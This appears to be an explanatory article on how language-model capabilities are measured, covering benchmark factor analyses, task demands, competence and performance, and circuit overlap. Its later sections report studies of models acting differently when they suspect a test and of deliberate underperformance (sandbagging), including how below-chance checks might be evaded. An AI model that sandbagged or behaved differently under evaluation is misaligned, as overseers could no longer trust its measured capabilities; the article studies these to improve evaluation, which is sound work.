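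Suppose that sums in numerals have a loading of 0.90 and sums in Spanish words a loading of 0.85. The one-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If a tester observes 0.82, only the excess of 0.055 needs another explanation. To see how large that excess is, the tester divides it by the variation that g leaves unexplained, which gives the partial correlation:

(0.82 − 0.765) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.055 / 0.230 ≈ 0.24

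Any two benchmarks with these loadings would correlate at 0.765, even if one of them tested geography, so a correlation of 0.82 is not strong evidence that both tests measure addition. Only the partial correlation of 0.24 is evidence of something specific to this pair.

The raw and partial correlations can also point in opposite directions. For example, we could add a test of Spanish-language questions about recipes, with a loading of 0.80 (all these figures are invented).

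| Pair of tests | Predicted from g | Observed | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in Spanish, sums in numerals | 0.765 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Sums in Spanish, recipes in Spanish | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The raw correlations suggest that the Spanish sums belong with arithmetic. After allowing for g, they have slightly more in common with the recipes.

Estimating a partial correlation this small requires many models. Even if the tester knew g exactly, a partial correlation of 0.24 from 96 models would have a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.42. With 29 models the interval would be about −0.15 to 0.56, so the two tests might have nothing in common beyond g. If they do, it may be something other than an ability, such as a multiple-choice format or the same lab's models having seen the answers to both tests during training.

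### Factor analyses from 2023 and 2024

Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations and can fit several factors at once. It separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks from a broad collection called HELM. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Scores on all three rose with model size. According to Kearns, comprehension explained the most shared variance (33%) and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

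The sample was very small, with about as many models as tasks. The three-factor model reached 0.70 on one standard index of fit, for which social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues also warned that the factors found in any such analysis depend on which tasks it includes.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more data, with 591 models on twelve tests. They first grouped the tests using a theory of human abilities that separates reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They got one with a general factor, whose average loading was 0.81, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability", and it correlated with parameter count at about 0.6.

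These two analyses found different numbers of factors, and later ones have not resolved the difference. Maimon and colleagues reported eight factors in 2026, from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends on the models, the tasks and the rule for deciding whether to keep another factor, so a tester can't show that addition is a separate ability just by citing the number of factors in one analysis.

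### How much of the general factor is size?

Kearns suspected that the largest factors in the earlier studies mostly measured model size. Psychologists never had to control for this because people have no parameter count that predicts their test scores. He took 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard and used their accuracy on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm.

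The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from parameter count and measured how far each model scored above or below it. The average correlation between subtasks in these differences was 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between subtasks, but well over half of it remains among models of similar size.

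Next he fitted an ordinary factor model with five factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and a curve based on size explained 47% of the variation in models' positions on it. His alternative, the "structured capabilities model", makes size a cause of capabilities, and capabilities a cause of scores. For a model with n parameters, its level on capability k is

c_k = w_k log(n) + ε_k

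where w_k is the effect of size on that capability and ε_k is what size does not explain. Each score is then a weighted sum of the capabilities plus an error specific to the subtask. Kearns also transformed the accuracies, because accuracy flattens out near chance and near 100%, so that a straight-line model fits it badly.

With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion produced by size. His own results give reason to doubt this. When he used the transformed accuracies without a size term, the three largest factors accounted for almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation alone had broken up the dominant factor. The factors in the full model also still varied with size, and curves fitted to size explained 38%, 55% and 42% of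 the variation in the three largest.

The statistical comparisons are mixed too. Adding size improved the two indices that reward good fit with few parameters, but the version without size did slightly better on the indices that measure fit alone. Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one subtask at a time, fitting to the bottom 80% of scores on it, and predicting the top 20%. He compared his model with a method that uses principal components, which are weighted sums of the benchmark scores chosen to capture as much variance as possible.

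| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the improvement in the average came from one subtask, in which language models work out when someone was free to do something. The study does establish that model size is a large part of what these benchmarks have in common, and that capability estimates predict new scores much better than size alone.

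### Economic benchmarks on a 2026 leaderboard

Developers of the most capable models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so researchers who study those models must adjust for something else. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date. The data came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same benchmarks. After exclusions, Zhu had 421 model configurations (one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings) and twelve benchmarks. The main analyses use the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

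Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In GDPval, for example, judges compare pairs of outputs on professional tasks, and in τ³-Banking a model carries out banking requests under a set of policies. The other eight cover areas such as scientific knowledge, physics problems and following instructions. Buyers and regulators look at scores on the four work benchmarks, and Zhu asked whether those scores measure anything the other eight don't. Zhu set thresholds before the analysis and reported the failures along with the successes.

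| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variation | 50.5%, met |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, narrowly missed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor survives the retention rule | None did, not met |
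| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the improvement excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | 0.037, interval 0.019 to 0.055, met with linear methods |

The retention rule was parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than random data of the same shape would produce by chance. The leading dimension had a value of 9.53, against a chance threshold of 1.79. The next had 0.91, against 1.57, so the rule kept one. (With one factor, its share of the common variance is 100% by definition. To get a meaningful share, Zhu calculated the 74.5% from a solution with three.)

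Zhu adjusted for release date by subtracting a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores, then repeated the factor analysis. The general factor's share should collapse if the factor is only a time trend, and stay the same if it is unrelated to time. It fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points. The threshold of 15 is also poorly supported, since Zhu took it from a reading of Kearns in which correcting for size cut the dominant factor from 72% to 41%, and later acknowledged that this reading was mistaken.

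When Zhu kept three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one. But it is hard to call this an economic factor, because a general knowledge test that penalises made-up answers loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, and the three factors were strongly correlated.

To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. One prediction used only a model's average score on the eleven, and the other used three factors that Zhu re-estimated without the models being predicted. With ridge regression, a linear method that limits extreme weights, the factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The average alone explained 77% of the variance in economic scores, and the factors raised this to 81%.

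The improvement reversed with tree-based methods. Using factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu gives more weight to the linear result because the linear methods predicted better overall and tree methods work poorly when there are only 96 cases. That is reasonable, but the plan did not specify which method would count, so this success is less secure than it looks in the table.

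Even if the result holds, it supports only the conclusion that the twelve benchmarks contain some information that a single average loses. It does not show that economic ability is separate, because the factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. In addition, when GDPval was hidden, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the predictors. Hiding all four together would have been a sharper test, but Zhu did not do this.

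Two sensible checks can therefore give a tester opposite answers. Parallel analysis tests whether a second dimension is larger than chance would produce, which is hard to show with 96 cases. The prediction test measures whether extra dimensions improve predictions at all. An addition test could fail the first check and still give a buyer information that the general average doesn't.

Zhu's transformed data further complicate Kearns's account. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the accuracy scores, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%, whereas in Kearns's data the dominant factor broke up. The studies' different models and benchmarks may explain the discrepancy, but neither result holds for language models in general.

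### Single scales and what they leave over

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The data came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so this confirms Zhu's result less independently than it appears to.

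They concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposed a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology as a remedy. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on eleven standard benchmarks, so the set as a whole looks much like another measure of the general factor. But scores on one part of the set, picture puzzles in which the model has to supply the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. This could be a case of discriminant validity, but with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

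Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a single scale deliberately. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, and fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how quickly scores on b rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% along an S-shaped curve, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they used one for simplicity. The equation still works quite well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

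The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, and Epoch AI also publishes curves of the expected score on each benchmark for a model at a given level, which help in judging a single result. If a model gets 60% on an arithmetic benchmark where its index predicts 62%, the result adds little information about its arithmetic beyond what its general level already implied. A score of 20% would be a reason to look for a specific cause, such as a gap in its arithmetic or a problem with the format.

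Some of these departures follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern, using principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. Models scored high on the second if they were good at operating computers and office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five on this component were all Claude models.

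This second component was only borderline significant. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the dominant pattern in the data. Still, the component fits what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, and it shows how a developer's choices can produce a correlation between abilities. If one company trains hard on both coding and office tasks, scores on the two will correlate across the models on the market, whether or not the tasks use the same parts of a network.

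### From differences between models to parts of one model

Burnell and colleagues suggested that language models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure", because a few factors explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. The data do not establish this, because a factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas a component shared by several behaviours is part of a single network, and either can exist without the other.

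Suppose that labs improve arithmetic and Spanish every year through separate efforts, and that the two abilities use separate parts of each network. If scores on each correlate with release date at 0.8, and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is the one-factor formula again, with release date in place of g, and it is the same whether g stands for a mechanism, a budget or a release date.

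The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so the correlations are high. Among models released within a few months of each other, the correlations may be much lower. This difference could arise even if every model had exactly the same internal mechanisms.

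Adjusting for model size or release date does not solve this. Newer models also have better training data and methods, so adjusting for date removes real improvements in ability along with any correlation due only to timing. The remaining correlation could still come from an unmeasured factor, such as how much mathematics each lab put in its training data. Kearns makes no causal claim for his own model and recommends experiments on the networks themselves.

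Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. The difference matters to someone who plans to fine-tune a model on Spanish and wants to predict the effect on its arithmetic, which would probably change in the deep world but might not in the contingent one.

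Correlations also don't reflect differences in average score, so they reveal little about transfer between formats. In De Varda and colleagues' study, the thirteen models did far worse on sums in Spanish than on the same sums in numerals. If every model had lost the same proportion of its correct answers, the two sets of scores would have correlated perfectly, and a tester who looked only at the correlation could have wrongly concluded that numeral sums can substitute for Spanish ones.

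A weak correlation is also poor evidence that two abilities are separate. A shared component makes scores correlate across models only if it works better in some models than in others. Suppose two scores are S + A and S + B, where S is the contribution of a shared component and A and B are contributions specific to each test. All three are uncorrelated, and A and B each have a variance of 1. If S also has a variance of 1, the scores correlate at 1/2 = 0.50. If nearly all models have an equally good version of the component, so that S has a variance of only 0.1, the correlation is 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09.

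Lindsey and colleagues found an addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active both on plain sums and on the year in a journal citation. If every model on a leaderboard had an equally reliable version of this feature, the models' citation scores would differ mainly because some know more about journals. Citation scores might then have almost no correlation with arithmetic scores, even though disabling the feature in any of those models could damage both.

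## Experiments on conditions that affect many tests at once

Correlations across models provide little information about a component that works equally well in every model. Experiments don't require differences between models, because they compare a model with itself. The tester keeps the capability fixed, changes one auxiliary condition, such as the form of the question, and checks whether the score changes. A condition that affects the score on one test may well affect scores on others.

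### Task demands

Children may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or can't keep all of it in mind. Developmental psychologists have long faced this problem, and they use the term task demands for the challenges a test imposes on top of the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish task demands from difficulty. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes its task demands even if the arithmetic stays the same.

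They tested each ability twice, once with high demands and once with low. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The model wrote its answer in the high-demand version, and in the low-demand version the researchers checked whether it gave "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". They tested digit puzzles in the same two ways. For grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, and they also compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. They ran a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. The low-demand version of the Spanish sum would compare the probability of "sesenta y seis" with that of a wrong total.

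Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. Models generally did better on the low-demand versions, but the gap was smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for digit puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for problems like the chair and the coat. In one family of models, Pythia, the gap was often about the same at every size. Hu and Frank also gave the digit puzzles and word prediction tests to ten snapshots of a single model taken during its training, and the gap shrank as training went on.

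This matters most when a tester compares models. Hu and Frank measured most of their gaps in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an accuracy *p*, which gives more weight to a point gained near 100% than to one gained near 50%. With invented figures:

| Model | Low-demand test | High-demand test | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 85% | 0.46 |
| Small | 80% | 55% | 1.19 |

The models score 30 points apart on the high-demand test but only 10 points apart on the low-demand test. A tester who used only the high-demand version would attribute the 30-point gap to the ability being tested, although it comes largely from how well each model handles the demands of the question. The same effect could make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size.

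But some of the measured gap may come from guessing. A model with no ability to solve the problem still gets about half of two-way choices right, but it almost never writes "$1.50" by luck, so it will show a large gap without having any hidden ability. The grammar comparison avoids this because both of its versions offer two options, but it is the weakest of the three significant results (p = 0.046).

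### The gap in newer models

Small models from 2025 and 2026 still show the gap, but in some larger ones it has vanished or reversed. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models on subject-verb agreement in 101 languages, using pairs such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". They subtracted each model's accuracy when asked which sentence was correct from its accuracy when they compared probabilities directly. For Google's Gemma 3, in the seven languages with the most text online, the difference fell from 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 points at 27 billion. In the 36 languages with the least text, it was under 5 points at both sizes because even the direct scores were not far above chance, leaving little knowledge that asking could fail to reveal.

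Size does not explain everything. Post-training is the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it changed the result for the largest Gemma 4 model:

| Model | Direct comparison | Asked which is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, post-trained | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, before post-training | 85.6% | 84.4% | 1.2 |
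| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

After post-training, Gemma 4's direct score fell much further than its score for answering questions about grammar, though both fell. Chen and Jumelet interpret such falls as a loss of grammatical competence. But they scored the model on plain text before post-training and in its chat format afterwards, so the change of format may explain some of the fall.

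Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a different reason direct comparison can underrate a model. The study used 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Of the 17 models tested, the smaller ones did better on direct comparison. Four of the larger ones did significantly better when asked to choose, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 95.3%.

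Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and comparing their probabilities is unreliable. This matters less when the question contains both sentences and the model chooses between them. To test the explanation, Pasternak marked the stressed words with random strings of punctuation, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but less when the model had to choose, and the number of cases in which choosing was significantly better rose from five to twelve. The "low-demand" test therefore also places a demand on the model, because it requires reliable probabilities for text the model would rarely write.

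*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for either measuring probabilities or prompting on inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". A tester therefore can't assume that the probabilities show the model's true ability and that every lower score on a prompted test is due to difficulty with the prompt.

### Competence, performance and two errors

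Linguists and psychologists describe such cases using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a model can follow another person's false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

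Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. A system can be competent and still perform badly, or perform well without being competent, as in Harding and Sharadin's example of Kevin and the Ming vases. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily question a language model's successes but seldom its failures.

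They name two errors. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that failing a test always shows that the capacity is missing. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make this assumption wrong.

**Task demands** are the most familiar of these conditions, and they can distort comparisons between models and people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

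**Limits on computation** matter because a transformer can do only a limited amount of processing before it produces its next token. It may fail a problem with many steps if it must answer at once, but solve it if it can write out the steps first. An experimental model called Huginn shows the effect of extra computation without written steps, because researchers can choose how many times it repeats its internal processing. In one test, it had to fill a gap in a sentence about lamps made from glow sticks in jars, in which someone needs larger jars because something was too big. With the same parameters, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The amount of computation is probably the nearest thing to effort in a language model, and failure when computation is limited is poor evidence that the model lacks a capability.

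**Interference** occurs when another process disrupts a working mechanism. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but it still did badly on new sums until the answers it had memorised earlier faded.

Millière and Rathkopf decide whether a factor is auxiliary by asking whether the failure arises in parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. The answer depends on which successes count. For example, reading Spanish number words is auxiliary to the claim that the model can add, but not to the narrower claim that it can add in Spanish.

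This ambiguity also affects a dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, saw their scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without tools. If counting is auxiliary, meaning that the test requires it but it isn't part of the ability being tested, the drop is no evidence against analogical reasoning. But the claim that a model can find analogies in any ordered series arguably includes the claim that it can keep track of positions.

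Someone who claims that a model has a capability could also excuse every failure by saying that the conditions weren't ideal, much as Quine's view of testing allows endless revisions. Lampinen's experiment avoids this problem because it removed the suspected obstacle and performance recovered. Without such a test, the claim that an obstacle caused the failure is only a hypothesis.

The second error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because its method differs from the one people use. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that only looks up memorised sums can't add, since it will fail on new ones, but a model with a general method can add, however strange that method is. They are right that a method's generality matters more than its resemblance to ours.

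### Refusal and suspected tests

Even a capable model can score zero if it refuses to answer. In tests of dangerous knowledge, models can refuse so often that the score mostly measures refusal, which depends partly on how the model interprets the situation. A model has evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested, whether it says so or only registers it internally.

When a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, the kind of test mentioned makes a large difference to its responses. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave each of 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B 500 times and sorted the results by the content of the model's reasoning.

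| What the reasoning mentioned | Share refused | Share refused, each request weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| A test of capabilities | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| A test of safety | 79.8% | 73.6% |

Some requests might provoke both more suspicion and more refusals, and the last column reduces this problem. The difference remains, but these figures are still correlations. They come from one model and from requests that the researchers picked because they provoked the most suspicion.

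Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the hazardous chemistry questions it attempts, and refuses easy and hard ones equally often. If the grader counts refusals as errors, the model scores 46% when it refuses 42.6% of the questions and 16% when it refuses 79.8%, even though its knowledge of chemistry is the same in both cases.

Wording alone can change how often models comply with harmful requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to 35 open models with different introductions. Average compliance fell from 18.0% for the plain requests to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Believing that they were being tested therefore does not alone explain why the models complied less. The results also depended on the grading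 method, with 21 of 140 wording effects significant when a language model judged the responses but only one when a keyword search did.

### Several kinds of evaluation awareness

Nayan and colleagues tested whether evaluation awareness is a single ability. If it were, a tester could measure it once and correct for it everywhere. They applied six measures to up to 37 models. These included how well a model distinguishes transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, how strongly its internal activity separates the two, and how much a change of wording alters its compliance with harmful requests.

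Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant. Models that were better at identifying test transcripts changed their compliance less when the wording changed (a rank correlation of −0.79), and this held after adjusting for model size. Nayan and colleagues describe at least three weakly connected dimensions: an internal signal, the ability to identify tests, and how easily rewording disrupts that ability. With about 35 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, so the study could have missed modest correlations.

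A second experiment complicates this result. Nayan and colleagues took a vector for the difference between tests and real use and added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. The model became worse at telling test transcripts from real ones. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose or fell by 7.5 percentage points, depending on the vector's direction. On a third task, the model labelled every prompt from real use as a test. Random vectors had none of these effects.

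The −0.79 correlation had already linked the first two tasks, but measures based on the third did not correlate significantly with either. So, as with leaderboard scores, weak correlations across models do not rule out a common direction within one model. The evidence for that direction comes from a single model, and steering also has side effects.

Much apparent test awareness is also recognition of format. Nayan and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but 0.508 on prompts where benchmark formatting no longer indicated whether the prompt came from a test.

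The clues models use to recognise tests change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to decide whether prompts were tests and to explain why. Below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion, that share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the question. The explanations may not match what the network did, but an analysis of the input agrees with them. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5% of the tokens carried about 70% of the signal that a prompt was a test, compared with about 45% in the larger. Making a test look natural may therefore reduce detection more in small models than in large ones. In Nayan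 and colleagues' data, instruction tuning generally improved detection more than a modest increase in size did.

A model may detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, internal activity at some layer distinguished test prompts from real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. The signal may partly reflect differences in style and subject, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from user chats, but counting how often a model says "this is a test" is still a poor way to show that it hasn't noticed.

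### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately give wrong answers on a task it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If this is plausible, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Asking more questions of the same kind won't help, because the model can deliberately fail those too.

Clinical psychologists use a statistical check to detect faked impairment. A person who truly can't answer a set of two-choice questions will get about half right by guessing. The probability of getting 35 or fewer right out of 100 by luck is about 0.2%, so someone who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. The check rarely gives a false alarm, but it misses most people who fake.

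In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance on ten-option questions in four subjects when told to underperform. The preregistered criterion for success was that at least three of the twelve combinations of model and subject would fall significantly below the chance rate of 10%. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points on average. Two models mostly answered as usual, while the third chose one of the same two letters for 58% of its answers, regardless of the question.

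Harding and Sharadin's input-output check for whether a model is attempting a task would detect the third model, since its answers depended little on the content of the questions. The check might miss a model that worked out each correct answer and then gave a different one, because its outputs would change with the question, as they do with genuine errors. A below-chance score could reveal that strategy, but a model that deliberately kept its score just above chance would pass both checks. Cacioli's result applies to small models that follow an instruction, and larger models might underperform differently.

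### Which conclusions are at risk

Most of these conditions can make a capable model fail but can't make an incapable one pass. A low score may therefore not show that the model lacks the capability, but a high score on unfamiliar items is still largely reliable evidence that the model has it. Shortcuts and items that the model saw in training can make an incapable model pass.

| Condition | Usual effect on the score | Conclusion most at risk |
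|---|---|---|
| High task demands | Lowers it, often more for weaker models | Absence, and specificity when ranking models |
| Too little computation, or interference | Lowers it | Absence |
| Refusal | Lowers it if refusals count as errors | Absence |
| Suspicion of a test | Can move it either way | Absence, and transfer to ordinary use |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Absence |
| Shortcuts in the items | Raises it | Presence |
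| Items seen in training | Raises it | Presence |

To look for shortcuts, Pasternak removed the context that determined which word should carry the stress. Without it, the models should have scored at chance, but the larger ones did slightly better, which suggests that the sentences themselves contained clues to some answers. Scores with the context were much higher, so these clues explain only part of the models' success.

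Some of Hu and Frank's items were public before any of their models finished training. They argue that this matters little because they study the difference between two methods, and they see no strong reason for contamination to favour one of them. But it may favour their direct measure of word prediction, which reproduces passages exactly, since that is probably when having memorised them helps most.

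A model can also score well on accuracy when its answers depend on how a problem is presented. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on paired versions of problems about which items are in front of or behind others. On the longest chains, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but on nearly a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. GPT-5 did about the same. On chains of length 128 or less, both models were right at least 94% of the time and consistent on at least 87.9% of pairs. These results support a claim that the capability is present for problems of that length, but not for much longer ones.

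## Circuit and ablation studies comparing capabilities

A tester who suspects that two scores depend on the same part of a network can look for that part directly. Researchers find the components that matter for each task and count how many matter for both. They can then disable the components that matter for one task and check whether the model gets worse at the other. Some of these studies find that different abilities use mostly different components, while others find components that nearly every task needs. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the components.

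### Attribution patching

The most direct way to test whether a neuron matters for a sum is to change its activity and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They then run the first prompt again, but give one neuron the activity it had on the second. If this makes the model more likely to answer 102 instead of 101, the neuron carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sums. Testing every neuron in a model with a million neurons would take a million of these runs for each pair of prompts.

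Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that shows how the output responds to small changes inside the network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity z_i of each neuron i.
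2. Calculate L, the model's score for the original prompt's answer (101) minus its score for the alternative prompt's answer (102).
3. Calculate the gradient ∂L/∂z_i, which is how much L changes for a small change in that neuron's activity.
4. Multiply the difference in activity by the gradient: attribution_i = (z_i(original) − z_i(alternative)) × ∂L/∂z_i.
5. Add up the attributions over all the pairs for a task, and rank the neurons.

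Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and a gradient of 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds differently to the two sums but doesn't affect the answer has an attribution of zero, because its gradient is zero. A neuron with an activity of 3.0 on both sums also has an attribution of zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it, because its activity doesn't change. Neurons that help the model recognise a sum, or produce a number instead of a word, may well be in this last group.

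The estimate also assumes that effects are linear. If an effect levels off, the gradient at one point can be near zero even though a full swap would change the answer. To reduce this error, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, calculated gradients at several points between the two prompts.

### Overlap and its chance level

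The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Its value under pure chance depends on the length of the lists. If a network has N components and each list holds a random fraction p of them, the lists share p²N components on average, and together they contain 2pN − p²N. Dividing the first by the second gives

chance overlap ≈ p / (2 − p)

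The overlap expected by chance is 0.05% for lists that each hold 0.1% of the network, and 2.6% for lists that each hold 5%. An observed overlap of 3% would therefore be sixty times the chance level for the smaller lists but barely above it for the larger ones.

### Two tasks with mostly the same heads

Testers have reason to worry about shared components because tasks do not always have separate circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave the first clear case of reuse. It compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to supply "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them.

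Both tasks involve detecting a repeated word and using it to decide what to copy. Some attention heads detect the second "Robert" in the names task and the second mention of the pencil in the colours task. In the names task, "inhibition" heads then steer a later group of "mover" heads away from "Robert", so they copy "Matthew". In the colours task, other heads bring information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, which directs the mover heads to its colour.

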